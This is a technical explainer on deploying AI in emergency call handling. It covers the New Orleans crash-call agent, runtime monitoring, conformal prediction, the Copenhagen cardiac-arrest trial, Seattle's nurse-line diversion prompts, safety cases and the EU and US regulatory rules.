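In New Orleans, software speaks to some 911 callers, but only about car crashes. A single crash can bring in many calls, which delay people with other emergencies. *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement from the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 service, explains the rules. The system takes a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of an already reported crash. It names the location and asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller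 to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the system says that the district knows about the crash, asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report, and tells them they may hang up otherwise.

Ordinary software can check both conditions, because the telephone system records which operators are free and the dispatch log holds the location of the crash. The speech recogniser only has to recognise a "yes". If it mistakes a "yes" for something else, the caller waits for a person, as they would have without the system. Losing a call that an operator needed to hear is more dangerous. A caller may see a second crash 150 metres from the first, within the 200-metre radius, and take it for the one already reported, or may say "yes" and hang up without mentioning that a driver isn't breathing.

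Of every 20 calls about the same crash, the AI system handles 15 to 18, according to district figures in IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. A spokesperson said the district had audited every trial call and that "100 percent were processed properly", but the district didn't define "properly". Even an audit of 3,000 calls that found no errors would only rule out an error rate above about one in 1,000.

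Many people first heard of the system through a misleading report. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), in the Shreveport Times, said that AI would answer "instead of a human", although it said further down that emergency calls would still go to a dispatcher. Outlets including the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The Shreveport Times replaced the headline on 10 August and had apologised by the next day, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). A centre that copied the system described in the headline would have taken on a far greater risk than New Orleans did.

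According to its own explainer, the district has used the system since autumn 2023. Its director, Fasold, gives the period as "the past two years" in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*. He writes that the district won't extend the system to other 911 calls unless it can ensure that the system works. He is more relaxed about the non-emergency line, and told Axios that a mistake there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is true only if the agent on that line recognises callers who have an emergency and rang the wrong number.

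### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The conditions in New Orleans are easy to check, but a service may also want to keep a network away from calls unlike those in its training data, and such calls are harder to define. A runtime monitor is a separate check that can flag, block or hand over a network's output during operation. One common kind looks for inputs that differ substantially from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between inputs that look different, which for a recogniser would include a call from inside a helicopter, and inputs with a new kind of content, such as an emergency that never occurred in the training calls.

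The monitor may itself be a neural network, such as an autoencoder, which learns to compress each training input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar call. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 ordinary calls have an error below 4, and the service flags every call above that. A call from a helicopter might have an error of 9 and be flagged. At Copenhagen's volume, the monitor would also flag about 1,300 ordinary calls a year.

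But many wrong answers occur on familiar inputs. The man who said his wife was making a snoring sound spoke clearly on an ordinary line, so his call might have an error of 2. The monitor would then let the recogniser's wrong answer through.

Checking single calls is less accurate than checking many together. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared tools for detecting distribution shift in satellite and aerial images. Most tools that judged one image at a time took a few milliseconds or less, but their accuracy was modest. Tools that compared a whole batch could be effective, but only after enough images had arrived. An emergency service that waited for enough calls would detect the shift too late for the first patients affected.

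The service also has to decide who takes the flagged calls. Suppose a voice agent answers 200 non-emergency calls a day and hands 10% of them to dispatchers, who can manage the 20 extra calls. On the night of a storm, it might receive 1,000 calls and hand over 40% of them because wind noise makes them unfamiliar. Dispatchers would then get 400 extra calls on their busiest night. The service should test its handover rule on recordings from such nights.

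### Conformal prediction

A service can also hand over calls when the network is uncertain, but it needs a rule for how much uncertainty is too much. Conformal prediction provides one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how it turns any model's rough measure of confidence into a set of plausible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. For the recogniser, the possible answers are "arrest" and "no arrest", and the set may contain both.

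Suppose the service wants to miss no more than 1% of arrests. The engineer collects 200 past arrests that played no part in training and gives each a nonconformity score, which is high when the network found the true answer implausible. A simple choice is

$$s = 1 - p$$

where $p$ is the highest probability of an arrest that the network gave during the call. The call about the snoring woman peaked at 0.38, so its score is 0.62. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

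$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 201 \times 0.99 \rceil = \lceil 198.99 \rceil = 199$$

where $n$ is the number of past arrests, $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is therefore the 199th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the system treats every call with a probability of at least 0.03 as a possible arrest. Writing $\hat q$ for the threshold, the guarantee for a new arrest is

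$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le \hat q) \ge 0.99$$

The proof relies only on ranking the new arrest's score among the 200 old ones. If the new call is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places. The system misses the arrest only if its score takes one of the last two places, which has a probability of 2/201, or 0.995%. Using the 198th score, which seems natural because 198 is 99% of 200, would have raised the probability to 3/201, or 1.49%. With fewer than 99 past arrests, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the system would have to treat every call as a possible arrest.

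The guarantee limits missed arrests but not false alerts, so even an inaccurate network can meet the target, though only with a very low threshold. If the 199th arrest had a probability of just 0.0005, and 40% of all calls reached that level, the system would mark 52,000 of Copenhagen's 130,000 calls a year. The Copenhagen recogniser misses about 15% of arrests at its present threshold, so meeting a target of 1% would probably add a great many false alerts.

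To decide which calls to hand over, the engineer repeats the procedure for "no arrest", using ordinary calls. The nonconformity score is now $p$ itself. With 1,000 ordinary calls and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, say 0.10. The only plausible answer is "no arrest" when $p$ is below 0.03 and "arrest" when it is above 0.10. Between the two thresholds, both answers are plausible, and the system could prompt the dispatcher to ask about breathing again.

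The service has to check how many calls fall in this middle range. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that a system with two possible answers could meet a 90% target by giving a single correct answer in 80% of cases, both answers in 10% and a single wrong answer in the rest. A nearly useless system could also meet the target by giving both answers in 90% of cases and being wrong in the rest.

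### An average, not a promise to each caller

The ranking argument requires the new arrest and the 200 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 201 cases was equally likely. Independent calls to an unchanged service satisfy this. If the service installs a new telephone system after collecting the 200 arrests, the new arrest is no longer exchangeable with them, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also fails if the 200 cases include only arrests that dispatchers recognised, because those were probably easier to recognise. A flu epidemic that only adds calls without arrests does not affect the 1% target, because the engineer set the threshold using arrests alone. It would invalidate the guarantee in the more common version of the method, which sets one threshold using arrests and other calls together.

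Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across callers. Suppose callers with a certain first language report 3% of cardiac arrests. The system could miss 25% of theirs and 0.25% of everyone else's, and the overall miss rate would still be just under 1%. Mehrtens and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in networks that sort skin lesions into seven types. Overall, the sets contained the right answer at the guaranteed rate, but they did so more often for ordinary moles and less often for every other type, including melanoma.

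The engineer can set a separate threshold for each group of callers, but each threshold requires at least 99 past cardiac arrests from that group. At Copenhagen's rate, collecting that many would take about four years for a group with 3% of the cardiac arrests.

The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of 200 past arrests. A service has only one such set, which may by chance contain unusually easy calls. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true coverage for a given set, which in this example is

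$$\text{Beta}(199,\, 2)$$

This implies a 40% chance that the service's true miss rate is above 1% and a 5% chance that it is above about 2.35%. With 1,000 past arrests, the chance of a miss rate above 2% would fall from 9% to about 0.5%. A service that needs to be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1% should therefore use the test sizes from the earlier section or set a stricter conformal target.

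### Tests of monitors when conditions change

The conformal guarantee can fail when a network is used at a new hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics. On slides from two other clinics, the prediction sets contained the right answer less often than promised. Resetting the threshold with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the promised rate. A dispatch centre that buys a cardiac arrest recogniser from another city would likewise have to collect its own cardiac arrest cases first to reset the threshold.

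In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the prediction sets from models of kidney-disease risk should have contained the right answer for 90% of patients, but in a different patient population they did so for only 22–25%. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a single answer, so they looked certain but were wrong about three quarters of the time. The paper recommends coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, as a warning signal for operators. But operators can calculate it only once they know the diagnoses, which for cardiac arrests in Copenhagen means waiting for the registry.

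A drift alarm gives an earlier signal by comparing recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period, without needing to know the outcomes. One version uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible probability, the alarm calculates the share of calls that scored below it in each period, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With a long reference period and $n$ recent calls, a gap larger than about

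$$\frac{1.63}{\sqrt{n}}$$

arises by chance about 1% of the time. Suppose 90% of calls in the reference period scored below 0.05, but only 80% of the last 500 did. The gap is at least 0.10 and the limit is 0.073, so the alarm goes off. With only 100 calls the limit would be 0.163, and the same gap wouldn't trigger it. Copenhagen receives 500 calls in about a day and a half.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a test of such an alarm on programs that screen messages to AI systems for harmful content. The alarm detected 86.8% of the changes the researchers constructed. These changes were large, because most of the changed messages were harmful and the reference messages were harmless. On mixed live traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the researchers reset the alarm using representative messages. If Copenhagen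 tested each batch of 500 calls at the 1% level, it would expect between two and three false alarms a year, or 14 with a similar increase.

A drift alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, using conformal predictions meant to cover the true answer in 90% of cases. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm for all eight, and the strength of the signal had almost no relation to the drop in coverage. The models were boosted decision trees, not neural networks. The worst failures came from models that depended mainly on one input, but Lee found that this warning sign didn't carry over well to neural networks.

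Some newer monitors try to react only when accuracy is likely to have fallen. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, present D3M, which draws many slightly different versions of a network's last layer. It measures how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the network on recent cases, and raises an alarm if that is more often than on familiar ones. They compared it with seven other monitors in three settings where accuracy was known to have fallen. These are the detection rates for five of the monitors after 50 cases:

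| Monitor | Heart disease at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the network's outputs (BBSD) | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Learns to tell new cases from old (CTST) | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Compares several separately trained networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Trains networks to disagree on new cases (Detectron) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

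A good result on another kind of data is weak evidence that a monitor will work on emergency calls, since the best monitor for heart disease was almost useless for photographs. Detectron did well throughout, but during operation it needs the original training data, which may be private medical records. D3M doesn't need that data, but its results for heart disease varied widely from run to run. After only ten cases, it detected 38%, 40% and 89% of the failures.

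Nguyen and colleagues also tried D3M on a hospital model that predicts death within 14 days. The model's accuracy barely changed over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. For the comparison in the table, they allowed false alarms in 10% of batches. At that rate, a centre that tested one batch a day would get about 36 false alarms a year. It would need a stricter setting or a quick way to check each alarm, such as having someone listen to 50 recent calls.

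### Fallbacks and downtime

An alarm is useful only if the service has something safer to switch to. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests that a robot's monitor could send its score to a separate supervisor, which would ask for help or hand control to an already validated stopping routine. The paper doesn't test such a fallback, but it recommends measuring how much usable time a warning leaves, as well as counting misses and false alarms. For a voice agent, a warning that comes after the caller has hung up is useless. The agent's fallback also has to be a person, because ending the call would leave the caller without help.

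A fallback should be simple enough to check thoroughly and shouldn't share the network's weaknesses. If the recogniser fails, dispatchers can work from a printed card that tells them to ask whether the patient is awake and whether they are breathing normally, and to treat two "no" answers as a cardiac arrest. The card works without a server or a transcript. Switching to the fallback has to be automatic or well rehearsed. In the 2014 outage, the backup hub in Miami went unused for hours because nobody switched to it.

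In the Copenhagen trial, the fallback was for dispatchers to work without the recogniser. Because of downtime, the recogniser processed only 74.7% of calls. At the trial's rate of cardiac arrests, the 57,081 calls it did not process would have included about 375 arrests. With 99.9% availability, it would have missed only about one or two arrests because of downtime.

The trial's design also meant that dispatchers couldn't tell whether the recogniser was running unless an alert appeared. A blank screen could mean that it had detected no sign of cardiac arrest, that the trial was suppressing its alert or that the server was down. In normal operation, dispatchers need to know whether the recogniser is working. It produces a new probability every second, so ordinary software could display "recogniser off" whenever five seconds pass without one. The service could also play a scripted cardiac-arrest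 call through the whole system every 15 minutes and check that the alert appears.

A second server would help, but how much depends on why the first one fails. If each were available 74.7% of the time and they failed independently, at least one would be available 93.6% of the time. But if both were too small for the same load, they would tend to fail together.

Monitors can also fail silently. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes monitors built on language models that reason before answering. When their output limit was too low, they reached it and returned nothing, and the surrounding software recorded a default score. A service should treat a missing score as a reason to hand over the call.

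### Testing the dispatcher as a safeguard

Services often rely on people and networks to catch each other's errors. The Copenhagen trial tested whether alerts improved dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. Whenever the recogniser flagged a possible arrest, the system randomly showed or suppressed the alert. Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls, then excluded 4,588, mostly because the registry showed no cardiac arrest. That left 654 calls, all with correct alerts.

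| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher missed the arrest | 22 | 32 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition is 2.6 percentage points, with a reported P value of .15. If alerts had no effect, about 15% of such trials would show a difference at least this large by chance. A standard test on the published counts gives a P value of about .23, but both values are well above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 6.8 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

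The trial by Blomberg and colleagues was too small to detect a benefit. They planned for a difference of 10 percentage points because the recogniser had beaten dispatchers by about that much on recordings. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the analysed cardiac arrests without seeing an alert, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. If the true benefit is 2.6 points, a trial would need around 3,500 arrests with correct alerts for an 80% chance of detecting it. At this trial's rate, that would take about seven years.

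Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had acted on every alert. The alert appeared on the screen in 22 of these cases and the trial suppressed it in the other 32, so only the 22 are evidence that dispatchers failed to act on alerts. Acting on every alert would also have caused 4,283 false alarms, or about 79 for each additional arrest recognised.

The analysis included only correct alerts, so it can't show how false alerts affected dispatchers or patients. It also leaves out the arrests that the recogniser missed, when the lack of an alert might have reassured a dispatcher who would otherwise have been suspicious. A service would have to measure both effects before deciding that alerts do no harm.

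Trials of other medical AI have mostly had better results. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 trials published up to July 2021, including the one in Copenhagen, and found that AI outperformed usual care in 30. Many of the trials were small and single-centre. Fifteen concerned camera examinations inside the body (endoscopy). A doctor can immediately look at a spot that the software marks on the image, whereas a dispatcher can only ask the caller another question, which may be one reason the Copenhagen alerts had less effect.

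### Alert fatigue and over-reliance

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after too many unhelpful ones. The analysis included 2,122 false alerts and 318 correct ones from the group that saw alerts. Dispatchers would have recognised about nine in ten of the 318 cardiac arrests without an alert. Only about one alert in 80 pointed to an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed, so dispatchers could reasonably come to expect nothing new from an alert.

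The trial doesn't establish that fatigue was the cause. The system showed only about five alerts a day across the whole centre, far fewer than a hospital monitor can produce on one ward. Dispatchers may have distrusted the recogniser from the start, and Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that dispatchers should have had more training. The service could separate these explanations by tracking how often dispatchers acted on correct alerts. If the rate fell from 60% in the first month to 30% in the last, fatigue would be the more likely cause. If it was 30% throughout, training or a clearer alert might help more.

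The service could reduce unhelpful alerts by withholding them when the dispatcher has already sent the full cardiac-arrest response. This could remove up to 2,764 of the trial's 4,283 false alerts. But it would also remove most of the correct ones, and only about 3% of the remaining alerts would concern an arrest. The service would have to present the remaining alerts as prompts to ask about breathing, because dispatchers who took them as diagnoses would soon learn that they were nearly always wrong.

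Over-reliance is the opposite problem. A dispatcher may accept a false alert despite good evidence against it, or stop looking for an arrest because the recogniser has not raised an alert. The harm depends on what dispatchers would have caught alone. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers who always followed the network would have missed the 10 arrests that only they recognised, but caught the 117 that only the network recognised. They would also have accepted all its false alerts. Dispatchers could miss many more arrests this way at a centre where many callers have accents that they understand but the network handles badly.

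A centre can measure over-reliance on the recogniser with acted calls. Suppose 40 dispatchers each take 50 calls, including ten cardiac arrests that the recogniser misses. The screen shows the recogniser as running for five of the ten and as off for the other five. If dispatchers recognise 150 of the 200 arrests when it is off but only 130 of 200 when it is running and gives no alert, the missing alert has lowered recognition from 75% to 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 19 percentage points, or wider if some dispatchers are much more easily influenced than others.

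Over-reliance also makes downtime more harmful, because dispatchers used to alerts may become worse at working without them. Suppose alerts raise the share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognise by two percentage points while the recogniser is running, but after a year that share is six points lower than it was before installation whenever the recogniser is down. At 74.7% availability, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out. The service could detect such a decline by switching the recogniser off for a few scheduled shifts each year, telling the dispatchers beforehand, and comparing the share of arrests they recognise with the share from before it was installed.

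## Deciding whether the evidence justifies deployment

By this stage a service may have test results, a list of known weaknesses, perhaps some proofs, and a plan for what happens when the network fails. Someone has to decide whether this is enough to justify using the network on live calls, and explain the decision to people who weren't involved in it.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries have written safety cases for decades. England's health service requires them from both the suppliers of clinical software and the organisations that use it.

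The case opens with a main claim, such as "adding these alerts will not increase deaths", and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. The writer gives evidence for each smaller claim and an argument for why together they establish the main one. The writer also lists the assumptions, for example that next year's calls will resemble the test calls. The case ends with what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is sound. The writer has to answer each defeater or leave it in the document as an open problem.

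People tend to neglect reasons for doubt once they have decided to go ahead. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

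### An alert that can only add help

The main claim in a safety case for the Copenhagen recogniser would be that adding its alerts to the centre's current practice won't increase deaths. This claim depends on at least four smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Ground for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software can't cancel, delay or downgrade a response | Review and tests of the ordinary software that displays alerts | A dispatcher may lose time on a false alert |
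| False alerts won't take too many ambulances from other patients | In the trial, acting on every alert would have meant 2.7% more ambulances | Even a small increase could delay help on a very busy night |
| Dispatchers don't treat a missing alert as reassurance | None, because the trial analysed only correct alerts | Over-reliance may grow over the years |
| Staff notice when the recogniser stops | A "recogniser off" display and regular scripted test calls | The display could fail too |

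The case assumes that the network, the threshold and the telephone system stay the same.

No evidence supports the third claim, so the service should work out how much harm could result if it is false. Of Copenhagen's 69 arrests a month, the recogniser flags about 59 and misses about 10. In the trial, a correct alert raised recognition by an estimated 2.6 percentage points. That would mean about 1.5 more recognised arrests a month, though the true gain could be zero. If the lack of an alert lowered dispatchers' recognition of the other 10 by 15 percentage points, the loss would cancel the estimated gain.

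A test with acted calls could probably detect an effect that large, so the service should run one before it gives the alerts to every dispatcher. It could still reasonably begin with a few dispatchers, because if the recogniser misses a cardiac arrest, a dispatcher still questions the caller and the ambulance service responds as it did before. The case for deployment also depends only on the alerts doing no harm. The trial didn't provide the evidence needed to claim that they save lives.

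### Why diverting callers needs stronger evidence

Suppose the network flags callers who don't seem to need an ambulance and prompts the dispatcher to send them to a nurse line. If the prompt is wrong and the dispatcher accepts it, the caller loses help they would otherwise have received. The service is also less likely to learn of the error, because the caller has left its system.

Suppose the service will accept one dangerous delay per 1,000 diverted callers. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, it has to follow 2,995 diverted callers and find no dangerous delays, according to the earlier sample-size formula. Testing whether the prompts match the dispatchers' protocol can't replace this follow-up, because the protocol itself may send some people to the wrong place.

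An average over all diverted callers can also understate the error rate among the additional callers diverted because of the prompts. Suppose dispatchers used to divert 1,000 callers a year, five of whom urgently needed an ambulance. With the prompts, they divert 1,320, of whom 13 urgently need one. The overall error rate rises from 0.5% to about 1%, but the rate among the 320 extra callers is 2.5%. This pattern is plausible because dispatchers would already have been diverting the most obvious cases.

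The nurse is a safeguard only if she recognises the emergency and an ambulance then comes quickly. A safety case would need figures for how often each happens.

### What Seattle could show

Seattle has used such a system since December 2023. Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen recogniser, supplies it. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Corti's software listens to all 911 medical calls and messages the dispatcher when it rates one as suitable for the nurse line. The fire department had not told callers about this, and the city had held no public review.

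The nurses work in Texas for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, order an ambulance or send a car. Patients get an Uber more than 1,000 times a year, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026). When the line opened in 2022, the department exempted ambulances the nurses ordered from the city's arrival-time standards and stopped tracking how long they took to arrive.

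That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She was later found dead in her apartment. AMR settled her estate's lawsuit in summer 2026. Her case shows what can happen when a dispatcher sends a caller to the nurse line, but it isn't evidence against the AI prompts because it predates them.

The department told Beekman that it had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. The main published result measured activity. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected this to 32%.

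Even the corrected figure doesn't show whether the extra diversions were right. They could have spared 32% more people an unnecessary ambulance trip, or they could include a cluster of errors like the one in the invented example. The prompts also may not have caused the rise, since a growing call load might have led dispatchers to use the nurse line more anyway. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the line more consistently, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He still considered the system validated and wanted to turn it on for more serious calls.

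The Copenhagen studies can't supply the missing evidence, because they tested whether a network recognises cardiac arrest in calls to a Danish service. A safety case for Seattle needs to show that a different system can recognise who can safely wait.

### The 2019 warning

A technology officer in Seattle's government raised one of the main grounds for doubt in 2019, years before the live prompts began. She warned the fire department that using AI on medical calls could worsen bias, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but these recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo named accents, disabilities and race.

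The concern is plausible because if the software mishears a caller's description of chest pain, the call may look less serious than it is. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, argues that without tests on every accent, age group and disability among likely callers, nobody can be sure that such a system works as required. The city cannot test every variety, but it could begin with the largest groups. Among callers who turned out to need an ambulance urgently, it could compare how often the software prompted a diversion for fluent English speakers and for everyone else. This again requires knowing what happened to the callers.

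Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires an assessment of tools that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The City Auditor examined the fire department's dispatch software, which recommends which units to send (Garcia and Jones, 2022, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). The department also published a draft impact report on a proposed fleet of up to three drones, invited written comments and scheduled four public meetings (Seattle Fire Department, 2026, *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses*). Corti's prompts had no such assessment. The Next Web notes that nobody has tested whether software that listens to emergency calls counts as surveillance under the ordinance.

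Cost is a poor reason to go without an independent review. The city paid about $233,000 for an outside audit of its police cameras, which produced 77 pages and 19 recommendations, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026). That is less than the roughly $260,000 it pays Corti each year.

### The replies, and what has happened since

The fire department and Corti both answer that dispatchers make every decision. The department says its approach is conservative, and it doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt. Corti says the higher number of diversions was in line with the department's protocols. It also says its contract bars it from using Seattle's calls to train models for other customers.

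Leaving the decision to a dispatcher is a safeguard, but it doesn't justify deployment by itself. If the prompts caused the 32% rise, they changed what dispatchers decided, and the city needs to know whether those decisions were better. Otherwise, the rise, which is the main published evidence of a benefit, doesn't show that the prompts help.

In September 2026 a council committee questioned the fire chief, Harold Scoggins. He said the department had adopted the tool to cope with a rapidly rising call load, and he acknowledged that it doesn't track calls after transfer (KIRO 7, *Humans must be in the loop*, 2026). Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). By November, no results or timetable had been published, and university researchers and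 civil rights experts were asking the city to suspend the prompts until it had a full public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary made partly with AI tools, adds that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI.

A reviewer would also have to decide whether the City of Seattle's *AI & Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) is relevant. It covers a product called Corti Assistant, which may be the note-taking software that the fire department plans to give its crews. If so, the assessment would not be evidence about the prompts.

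None of this shows that the prompts have hurt anyone. But on the evidence published by November 2026, a reviewer couldn't accept the claim that they are safe, because the city lacks the outcome data the claim depends on. Suspending the prompts could also do harm, since more ambulances would go to minor cases while other patients waited. The city could compromise by copying Copenhagen's design and suppressing a random half of the prompts. It would then follow up every caller whose call triggered a prompt, diverted or not, and compare the two halves. It would need about 4,700 calls in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dangerous delays from 0.5% to 1%.

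### What the EU AI Act requires

Seattle's system would fall into a regulated category if the city were in the European Union. Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, or triages emergency patients. The Copenhagen recogniser appears to fit the first description. The Act doesn't protect Seattle's callers, even though Corti is Danish, because it governs systems sold in the EU or whose output is used there.

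The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitably representative data and write technical documentation. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare in the instructions for use. The Act sets no figure, so the supplier has to justify why a sensitivity of 85% is appropriate for the intended use. A safety case is a natural way to do that.

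The system must log events automatically, and the centre that uses it must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to investigate missed arrests if the registry publishes its data only once a year.

For human oversight, the Act requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The centre must assign this job to people with the training and authority to do it. Having a person press the button is not enough to meet these requirements. A public body must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, and centres must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them, neither of which Seattle did.

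The Act lets suppliers of emergency-call systems check their own compliance without an outside body, so buyers shouldn't treat the resulting declaration as independent approval.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

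One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the European Commission's request. A supplier that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, but only once the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, when the two bodies aimed to finish the main set by the end of 2026. A centre buying a system before the standards are final should write its own accuracy requirements into the contract.

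### Binding rules and advice in the United States

American centres have no equivalent law. Two professors at Tulane University told IBTimes UK in August 2026 that no national policy specifically governs AI in emergency response. General rules still bind some of the parties:

- The FCC requires the companies that route 911 calls to certify the reliability of their networks every year. This covers matters such as backup power and says nothing about the accuracy of AI.
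- Civil rights laws forbid public services to discriminate by race, national origin or disability. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act applies this to decision-support tools in federally funded health programmes. Programmes must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Whether a dispatch centre is covered depends on its funding and role.
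- The FDA's requirements apply if the software counts as a medical device.
- A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. It doesn't bind cities or counties.

The second rule is weak for speech systems. A recogniser can work badly for some accents without taking national origin as an input, so a centre that checked only the list of inputs would miss the problem.

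The remaining guidance is advisory. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects favourable case studies and sets no accuracy thresholds. In one, the 911 director of Monterey County, California, reports that an AI system resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls in a month without a call-taker, and presents this as a 30.31% improvement in efficiency. The fact sheet doesn't report how many of the 2,920 callers had an emergency. Ramos sensibly recommends adopting AI in phases and keeping human judgement at the centre of critical decisions, but leaves each centre to decide what evidence should end a phase.

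### How aviation approves learned components

Aviation regulators match the evidence they demand to the harm a failure could cause. For large aeroplanes, the limit of one failure per billion flight hours applies only to failures that could destroy the aircraft. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur about once in 100,000 hours.

Engineers usually support the approval of aircraft software by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, but they can't trace a neural network's individual weights in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed "learning assurance", in which developers provide evidence about the data, the training and the finished network.

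The developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is allowed to operate. For a network that recognises runways in camera images, these might include distance, angle of approach, light and weather. The developer then shows that the data cover this domain and that the test data are independent of the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed. Engineers test the trained network, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

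The framework is still being developed. EASA's 2024 guidance covers networks that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal for comment, and a second, on particular fields of aviation, is due to follow. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for learned components from the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, was still a draft at the end of 2025. The ACAS Xu networks, whose properties verifiers can now check in minutes, are research prototypes.

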